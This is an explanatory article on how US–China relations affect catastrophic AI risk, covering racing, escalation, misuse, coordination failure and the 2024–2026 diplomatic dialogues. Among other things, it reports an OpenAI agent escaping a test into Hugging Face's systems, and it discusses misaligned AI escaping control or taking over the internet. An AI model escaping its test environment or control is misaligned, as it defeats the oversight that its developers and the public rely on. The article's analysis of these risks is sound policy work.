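# US–China relations and the risk from advanced AI

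## How relations between states raise or lower the risk from AI

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, which are among the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. The two countries are also nuclear-armed rivals that quarrel over Taiwan, trade and technological leadership. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how governments and companies can steer AI, ask whether relations between the two countries change the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. In such a catastrophe, AI systems might start or widen a war, a government might use AI against another country or its own people, or an AI system might escape human control. An escape would most likely result from misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

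Relations between states affect the risk of an AI catastrophe only indirectly, through things such as how long a company tests a model before releasing it or how a general interprets an odd signal on a screen. Calm relations would seem to lower the risk, since governments on good terms have less reason to hurry and more reason to believe each other in a crisis. But the overall effect is hard to determine, because bad relations may not affect all of these things in the same direction.

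American companies are ahead for now. After the Beijing summit of May 2026 with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduced both interviews. Neither man offered a measurement, and both had reason to talk up the lead. Among publicly available models, the best Chinese ones trail the best American ones by some months. That comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. A gap of months is small enough that the side behind can hope to close it and the side ahead can fear losing its lead.

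### Risk factors and security factors

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied the vocabulary for this kind of question in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, the dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers on the subject usually sort these risks by their main cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. Ord had earlier worked on global health, where researchers measure ill health in two ways. They measure how much of it each disease causes, and they estimate how much of the total would disappear if everybody stopped smoking. The second method captures the harm from smoking, which is not itself a disease but raises the chance of many diseases.

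Ord calls a condition a risk factor if it raises the chance of many different catastrophes without being a catastrophe itself, and a security factor if it lowers their chance. Hostility between great powers is an obvious candidate for a risk factor, and an established habit of talks between them is a candidate for a security factor.

Ord measures a risk factor by how far total risk would fall if the factor were gone:

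size of the factor = (chance of catastrophe with the factor as it is now) − (chance of catastrophe with the factor removed)

Ord's own example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and he thinks that removing the possibility of great-power war might eliminate as much as a tenth of that risk. A tenth would be about 1.7 percentage points, which on his figures is at least as much as the risk from all natural dangers together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. The method is useful because it puts a factor and a single danger on the same scale, so someone deciding where to spend effort can compare the risk removed by preventing wars with the risk removed by preventing pandemics.

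The amounts of risk attributed to different factors do not add up to the total, because they overlap. If a lung cancer required both cigarettes and asbestos, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts in full against each. In the same way, a disaster that required both a hostile rivalry and a badly tested model would count in full against both.

Researchers also cannot measure how US–China relations affect the risk from AI in the way doctors measured the effects of smoking, by following large numbers of smokers and non-smokers for years. There is only one US–China relationship to study, and no AI catastrophe has yet occurred. Ord's estimate of one tenth is a considered judgement about war in general, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI.

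### From tension to catastrophe

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare tried to trace, one at a time, the routes by which tension could lead to existential catastrophe. He had done most of this work at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. By tension he means a shared worry about an imminent conflict, and this worry may itself help cause the conflict. He sorts the routes into three kinds.

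Tension between states can raise the risk from AI even if no war takes place. It undermines cooperation against other dangers and intensifies competition, since leaders who expect a war make large and risky bets on new weapons. The nuclear arms race followed this pattern. The United States invented the bomb during a war, but the two superpowers built their great stockpiles, submarines and intercontinental missiles afterwards, when they feared each other but were officially at peace.

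The second kind is war itself, fought with nuclear weapons or with something worse that has not yet been invented. The third is war combined with another danger. The survivors might be too weak to withstand the next disaster, or the winner might use new means of surveillance and control to make its own system of government permanent.

Clare quantified the second and third kinds by splitting each route into steps and giving each step a probability. He estimated roughly a 35% chance of a serious direct war between great powers before 2100, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster resulting from such a war. In his model, more than 99% of the risk comes from future weapons, a category that includes military AI.

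The estimates for the steps on that route involve a lot of guesswork. Clare thinks that if somebody invents a weapon of this class, the chance that a state then deploys it is 5% to 30% without a war and 30% to 70% with one. He puts the chance that deployment ends in existential catastrophe at 0.1% to 15% without a war and 0.5% to 25% with one. Multiplying the low ends gives a risk of 0.005% in peace and 0.15% in war, a thirtyfold difference. Multiplying the high ends gives 4.5% and 17.5%, about a fourfold difference. War raises the risk in both cases, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Clare expected some of his figures to change by a factor of ten as research went on.

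Clare's omissions matter more for AI. He did not put a number on the first kind of route, tension without war, because he was too unsure how it worked. He thought tension could also lower the risk, since tense states may spend more on defences that also guard against accidents, and a divided world may be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. Several of the academics he consulted also objected that the model has no feedback loops, so it does not allow for a new technology making relations worse. This matters for AI because the US and China are quarrelling partly over AI.

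### Four pathways for AI

Clare's routes cover every danger that great powers pose. For AI alone, they reduce to four pathways, and most arguments about US–China relations and AI concern at least one of them.

Tense relations can raise the risk by encouraging racing, which means developing AI faster, and with less safety work, for fear that a rival will get there first. A government or company that believes its rival is close, and that losing would be very bad, may cut something that takes time, such as testing, and release a system with a fault that the testing would have caught. Tension mainly strengthens the belief that losing would be very bad, because the more a country distrusts its rival, the worse second place looks. Commercial competition can produce the same haste on its own, and how much would remain if the two governments were friendly is an empirical question. In a Fox News interview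 reproduced by Geopolitechs, Trump said he wanted some guardrails on AI, but that it was hard to propose them while the two countries were competing.

Military escalation is the second pathway. Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, recommend targets and steer weapons. In a crisis, such a system may misinterpret its inputs or act faster than the people in charge can think. Officers on the other side who already expect an attack will tend to see one, and their government will have to guess if it has no quick way to ask what happened. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is supposed to provide a way to ask. Escalation can also happen without a misunderstanding, because a state that expects its rival to become unbeatable through AI may decide to strike while it still can.

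The third pathway is state misuse, in which a government deliberately uses AI to cause harm, such as by launching a cyberattack on another country's power grid or conducting mass surveillance of its own citizens. Hostility between states gives governments a motive for such attacks and an excuse for the surveillance. State misuse depends less on foreign relations than the other pathways do, because a government may want to watch its own people even when it is on good terms with its rivals. A foreign government that wants to keep good relations with it may also choose not to object.

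The last risk is that the two countries fail to coordinate on misalignment, which can happen without a hostile act by either. A powerful AI system that escaped its makers' control would endanger both countries, whichever had built it. Both would therefore gain from sharing warnings and test results, and perhaps from slowing down together at a dangerous point where neither would slow down alone. But the other side can learn something about what a model can do from its test results. When relations are tense, officials treat that as a leak and do not share them.

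Only one of the four involves war. The other three mostly belong to Clare's first kind of route, which he could not quantify.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented figures illustrates what it would mean for relations between states to be a risk factor for AI catastrophe. Suppose three AI catastrophes are possible over some period. Racing and failure to coordinate can both lead to the first, the escape of a misaligned system, so there are four pathways to three catastrophes.

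| Catastrophe (invented figures) | Chance under tension | Chance under calm |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI system escapes control | 6% | 4% |
| AI starts or widens a great war | 2% | 1% |
| A state misuses AI on a catastrophic scale | 2% | 1.5% |
| At least one of the three | 9.7% | 6.4% |

The last row assumes the three dangers are independent and multiplies the chances of avoiding each one. Under tension, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.903, which leaves a 9.7% chance that at least one occurs. Under calm it is 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.985, or about 0.936, which leaves 6.4%. By Ord's measure, tension therefore adds 3.3 percentage points of risk. That is more than the entire risk from either war or misuse in the example, but only about a third of the total, and the rest would remain even under perfect calm.

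Real dangers of this sort are not independent. If they overlap completely, so that the smaller ones occur only when the largest does, the totals are 6% and 4%, and tension adds 2 percentage points. If no two can occur together, the totals are 10% and 6.5%, and tension adds 3.5 points. The difference between these two cases is modest, but the answer could change much more if one danger set off another. For example, a war scare over Taiwan might persuade developers in both countries to drop their safety tests, and the 6% in the first row would then be too low when it mattered.

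Better relations may also raise one risk while lowering another. Suppose calm still reduces the risks in the first two rows, but doubles the chance of catastrophic misuse, from 2% to 4%, because each government stops objecting to what the other does at home. The total risk under calm is then 8.8%, and the benefit shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to about one. If misuse rose to 5%, the benefit would be gone. Clare found the same difficulty in his study of war. A country that cuts its forces to calm a rival makes war less likely, but makes the rival more likely to win if war comes anyway. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad the rival's victory would be, and much of the disagreement over US–China policy on AI is about this question.

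Relations between states have several parts, and one can improve while another worsens, which the table's two columns don't show. When Trump flew to Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi met him at the airport and the two men hugged at the foot of the aircraft stairs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that their meeting also came amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Anyone who claims that better relations have reduced the risk needs to say which part of relations improved and which of the four pathways it affects. Warmth between two leaders might well help in a military crisis, but it is less clear why it would lead a company to spend longer on safety tests.

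If the danger from advanced AI lasts ten years, one year of good relations between the US and China will reduce it only a little, unless that year produces arrangements that still work when relations are bad.

### Official contact on AI since 2024

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in 2024, and more than two years passed before the next. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran it, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. Meetings became much more frequent in 2026. These are the main official meetings up to early December of that year.

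- 14 May 2024, Geneva. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one.

- November 2024, Lima. Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, met at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

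- 14–15 May 2026, Beijing. Trump and Xi held the summit whose dates and results the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, set out in a paper for American policymakers, Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two had agreed to open a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

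- September 2026, New York. Officials held the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration shortly before Xi's state visit. It formed part of the eighth round of trade talks, as China's Commerce Ministry explained in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

- 23–25 September 2026, Washington. During the state visit Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel and on a continuing AI dialogue, with the next round to follow in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Researchers keep that word for something narrower, AI far beyond human ability, so a reader of official American statements has to check which sense applies.

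- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met for about an hour beside that year's APEC summit. Trump said afterwards that they had talked about AI, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report that drew on Reuters. Whether the November round of the dialogue took place is unclear. As late as 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it only as set for that month.

- 14–15 December 2026, Miami. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, are due to meet. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be the fourth meeting between the two men in eight months.

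## The case for calming relations first

On one view of AI risk, frequent meetings like those of 2026 could do more good than any single safeguard, because calm relations would act on all four pathways to catastrophe, while most safeguards address only one. For example, testing may catch a faulty model before its release, and a rule that humans decide on nuclear launches may stop a machine's error from starting a war.

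Safeguards also work only while governments and companies follow them, and a war between the US and China would give both countries reasons to abandon them. In Clare's estimates, a state is much more likely to deploy a dangerous new weapon during a great-power war than in peacetime. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks tensions well short of war also make safety efforts harder. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), she warns that if each country sees every AI advance by one as a loss for the other, "safety cooperation becomes politically difficult precisely when it is most necessary".

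### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The aim was to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replied that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The paper examines what follows if the advocates of a race are right about superintelligence, without trying to predict whether it will arrive.

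The advocates assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would not be defenseless. The advocates also assume that governments are rational, care above all about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to race.

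The danger of war follows from both assumptions together. Chinese leaders who understood that an American project would cancel their nuclear deterrent would have a reason to stop it before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a small nuclear weapon. This conclusion also assumes that the attacker expects the fighting to stay limited, because a government that expected full nuclear retaliation would lose as much by attacking as by waiting.

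Katzke and Futerman reject three ways in which the US might race without much risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the US would have no Chinese project to race against. The US might hide its project, but the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that the US would have no time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the US gains little by leading, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Supporters of the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) start from the same threat of attack but hope to use it as a deterrent.

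Loss of control depends less on how governments behave. A decisive advantage alone would make it severe, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers' army. It becomes more likely if capabilities jump suddenly, because control methods that worked on one system might fail on a far stronger one, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman add that racing states would move resources from control research into making systems more capable, a claim researchers have also examined with formal race models. Katzke and Futerman do not quantify the risk, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely, and worse, than someone who does not.

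The same advantage could also concentrate power inside one country. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have an overwhelming edge over everyone else at home, and could carry out a coup far more easily. This argument also assumes that no institution could restrain them. Katzke and Futerman think a project built quickly and in secret would leave little chance to create one that could. The argument is most persuasive to people who want to race in order to protect liberal democracy. Protecting liberal democracy would not give China's leaders a reason to hold back, though they might fear a rival centre of power.

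### How much trust restraint requires

Advocates of racing could accept all this and still say a race is unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs, arranged here to fit their description of the game.

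| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10 for you, 10 for the rival | 0 for you, 2 for the rival |
| **You race** | 2 for you, 0 for the rival | 1 for you, 1 for the rival |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to you, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that treaty inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

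The threshold is low because a country that holds back while its rival races gets a score of 0. That is only one point worse than if both race, yet the case for racing depends on coming second being a disaster. With a score of −50, the required confidence rises to about 86%.

Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* implies a high threshold. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control of their own, they will build. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% confident that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and domestic abuse of power, which would make racing less attractive and lower the threshold. Still, the two governments may need a lot of confidence in each other,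 which better relations could help create. Inspections can provide some of it, and a record of kept promises can add to it.

The argument covers only superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out, since it would need the very largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. That expectation looks less certain in 2026. A private company, Anthropic, developed Mythos, the model whose skill at finding software flaws prompted the push for new US–China talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by July about 150 organisations in 15 countries had joined Anthropic's programme to strengthen their defences. If superintelligence arrives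 as the next version of a product like this, inspectors will struggle to separate the forbidden project from ordinary business.

### Chinese calls for cooperation on equal terms

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argues that the two governments can start cooperating before they trust each other. She notes that experts from both countries already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial talks, and she concludes that the main obstacles are political. She asks governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to let scientists meet without fear of travel difficulties afterwards. She would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two countries' interests overlap most clearly, and with emergency contact points between agencies.

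Her evidence is a series of hostile moves in 2026. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that came surprisingly close to the American frontier, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies. China's national vulnerability database reported a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao also criticises her own government for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks.

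She is encouraged by an accident that summer, when an OpenAI agent got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The episode gives her case only limited support, because anyone can download an open model without the Chinese government's cooperation.

Chinese officials and scholars say the US must treat China as an equal if the two countries are to work together. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects several statements from around the May summit. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, but said China would not submit to rules written by the US alone.

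Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ran into this condition in September when he called for slower AI development in an essay that also urged tighter chip export controls on China. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei talked about China and only lightly touched on slowing down. They found the wider Chinese technology and policy community sceptical of a slowdown, which they distinguish from rejecting it. Some influential policy experts told them they were interested in a slower pace.

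On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which has far more authority than a newspaper, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The author writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The essay also blames geopolitical rivalry for eroding trust between great powers and delaying joint risk assessment and controls on military AI. It singles out unilateral export controls by "certain countries" and opposes putting one country's security above another's.

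*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. Other senior figures have different priorities. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI in September, he put deepfakes and influence operations first and did not mention human extinction.

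The essay's remedies are also milder than its warning. Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. None of these would help control a misaligned system, so the plan works only if the trust carries over to harder subjects in time.

### American proposals based on shared interest

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has held unofficial talks on AI and security with Xiao's centre since 2019, completing 14 rounds by June 2026. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, said the talks took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He compared them to the Cold War, when American and Soviet officials sometimes managed to discuss shared dangers. His colleague Ryan Hass said that several meetings might achieve nothing before one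 suddenly achieved a lot.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the official dialogue to be similarly modest. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous skills and keep those models within safe environments. Neither government would have to make concessions in return for the other's actions. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Each side already had its own reasons for that policy, so the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

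This approach avoids the need for trust, but it gives up the main benefit that Katzke and Futerman want. Parallel action can produce only what each country would do on its own. In a trust dilemma, each country holds back because it expects the other to, and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out such conditional restraint for now. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, proposes a way to move from parallel action to conditional restraint. He would start with narrow agreements on extreme risks and crises, and invest in verification (checking that the other side is keeping its word) so that larger commitments become credible later. Relations would then calm partly because the countries cooperate, which is nearly the reverse of calming relations first.

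### What calm might cost

Opponents worry that the US would make concessions that reduce safety more than calmer relations would improve it. Amodei argued that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" its companies have over authoritarian rivals, above all China. By his reasoning, a six-month lead allows up to six months of extra testing, and a chip sale that cut the lead to three months would halve that time. Even granting Xiao's request for no new restrictions just before a dialogue might have ruled out new measures for much of 2026, with leaders or officials meeting in May, September, November and December.

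MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the talks do not require such concessions. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they reject trading chips for limits on China's open models. Their opponent Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, agrees that tighter controls would not prevent cooperation on safety.

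Chinese writers separate the two subjects less sharply, as the reaction to Amodei and the *Qiushi* essay both showed. Even so, Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel less than two weeks after the Foreign Ministry had dismissed Amodei's essay, and while American chip controls were still in force. So the two governments can agree on measures that demand little of either side without first resolving their dispute over chips. It is much less clear whether they could also agree to limit their most advanced projects. Chatham House, a think tank in London, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present, because the US has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty and China cannot let outsiders inspect confidential models and training processes.

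Anyone who wants to calm relations first has to say which concessions they would refuse, and how an agreement would work without the inspections that China rejects. If they rely on *The Manhattan Trap*, they also have to accept that the US should give up a superintelligence project if China does the same, even though the US might get there first. Their case also depends on the claim that hostility between the two governments causes much of the haste in AI development. If so, a lasting improvement in relations should lead developers in both countries to test their models for longer before release.

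## The case for staying ahead first

Supporters of staying ahead doubt that friendlier relations between governments would be enough to make developers test for longer. They think a company takes extra time over safety when its nearest rival is far behind. A lead also gives a government something to bargain with, and some protection if the rival uses its own AI against it. Good relations provide these things only while the rival keeps its word, and relations can worsen much faster than a country can rebuild a lost lead.

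### The argument in steps

The claim that a lead buys time for safety has five steps.

1. Making a powerful model safe takes time. Developers have to test it, study why it misbehaves and fix what they find, ideally before they use it to build the next model.
2. A country whose developers stop for this work loses ground to a rival whose developers carry on.
3. It can therefore stop without falling behind only if it starts far enough ahead, or if the rival stops too.
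4. The rival may refuse to stop, or may promise to and cheat, and outsiders would have trouble checking.
5. So a country that wants time for safety should secure a lead and then spend part of it.

The bargaining argument is that a country that is behind has a reason to accept limits on both sides, because if talks fail, the leader will probably pull further away. If the leader falls behind, its offer to slow down is worth little. Noahpinion's August 2026 list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommends extending the American lead both to gain time to manage risks and to increase leverage. But the country that is behind may also see a reason to refuse, since a freeze at current levels would keep it in second place.

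Protection against misuse is the simplest of the three. A government whose companies have the best model for finding software flaws can repair its own systems before a rival has a similar model. The stakes rise as AI becomes more powerful. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a country of 10 million people, all as able as Nobel laureates. If only one government had such a workforce, others would depend on its goodwill.

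### A numerical illustration

The table uses invented figures. Suppose a dangerous stage of AI development calls for six months of safety work, during which the leader's models do not improve. Then:

lead at the end = lead at the start − leader's delay + rival's delay − time the rival gains by copying

| Case (invented figures, in months) | Lead at the start | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Gained by copying | Lead at the end |
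|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Short lead | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Short lead, and the rival also waits | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Long lead, and the rival copies | 12 | 6 | 0 | 7 | −1 |

A country with a 12-month lead can spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead, but a country with a three-month lead would end up three months behind. If its rival also paused for six months, the country with the shorter lead could do the same work and stay three months ahead. An agreement that both sides kept would therefore be worth as much to it as six extra months of lead. Supporters of staying ahead can accept this arithmetic, but they doubt that the rival would wait.

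The leader also can't use the same month of its lead twice. If it starts 12 months ahead, uses six of those months on one generation of models, and the next generation needs another six months of work, it will have no lead left unless it has regained ground in between.

### What must be true for a leader to spend its lead

The leading country has to know roughly how far ahead it is. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country might have the best model on a benchmark while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example through a cyberattack the victim cannot detect or repair. A government that cannot tell whether its lead is three months or 12 months will probably plan as if it were three.

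Somebody also has to control the lead, and no single company does. If the best American company is 12 months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, and it stops for six months, its domestic competitor overtakes it after one month. The country can use its 12-month lead only if the leading companies slow down together. Amodei (2026) accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan includes common limits among companies in democratic countries, and he says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

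The extra time must also be useful. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the failures that now worry him. He believes researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The lead must last for as long as the leader needs to use it. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If a rival can catch up this way, the leader loses part of its lead whenever it sells access to its best model.

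The leader also has to be willing to use its lead. A government that regards second place as a disaster may hold every month of that lead in reserve and never find a good time to use it.

### The Trump administration's position

In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

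He set out the policy more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to the Treasury text quoted in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He presented the new dialogue on "superintelligence", meaning AI in general, as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, and to warn each other of serious incidents. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* noted that he made no commitment to limit the speed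 of development.

On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the leaders' agreement on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". So he sees no conflict between talking to China and trying to stay ahead of it, as long as the talks do not touch the pace of development.

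Trump has been warier of new rules. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reported both statements. The Straits Times attributed his reluctance to a wish to preserve American leadership. In a CBS interview in November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. But Chinese rules have required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, though they deal largely with content.

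The administration has therefore adopted the first half of the argument, that the United States must lead, without promising to use any of that lead for safety work. Amodei does credit the White House with advocating steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. But evaluators can only report that a model needs more work, and a company or government still has to decide to wait.

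### Amodei's position

Amodei does want to use some of the lead to slow down. He changed his mind about the pace because, in 2026, AI began to speed up the building of better AI and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

His most recent statement is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from 30 November. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wants developers to slow down enough to stay safe, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily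 try a 14-day version.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay automation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model. In the group's median estimates, the rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the 14-day version lasted throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, but a lead of several months might cover delays of this size.

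Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei's "extra year or two" is also longer than the months-long gap between the two countries' best public models. To get that much time, he needs the American lead to grow or China to slow down too.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, argued for a larger American lead, based on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. An analysis cited in the paper puts the output of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, at 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder. Yet the gap in model quality is much smaller, so an enormous advantage in hardware has so far produced only a modest lead in AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China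 AI Competition* questions the assumption that the decisive period will last only about two years, and notes that Amodei made a similar two-scenario argument in January 2025. If the contest lasts for decades, the United States would have to hold its lead for that long. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back.

### China's pursuit of self-reliance

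Chinese leaders start from the danger of depending on other countries for technology. In a 2018 speech to members of China's science and engineering academies, Xi said that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them, and that it could guarantee its economic and military security only by holding them itself. In April 2025 he applied this idea to AI at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, calling for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, and for AI systems that run on technology China controls. He also said AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency plans.

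The reasoning closely parallels the American case. If a country runs its AI on foreign chips, a foreign government can cut off its supply, perhaps during a crisis. Its diplomats negotiate under that threat, and its engineers cannot be sure what foreign software might do. If China agreed to slow down while it still depended on American technology, it could do little if Washington broke the deal. With its own chips and models, China could decide for itself how fast to develop AI.

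Chinese companies seem to act on this, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Bessent said on 20 November that they had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, as they tried to build their own. He guessed that their chips were "many years behind". He had an interest in saying so, but we would expect weak demand for a better foreign chip if buyers thought the supply could stop.

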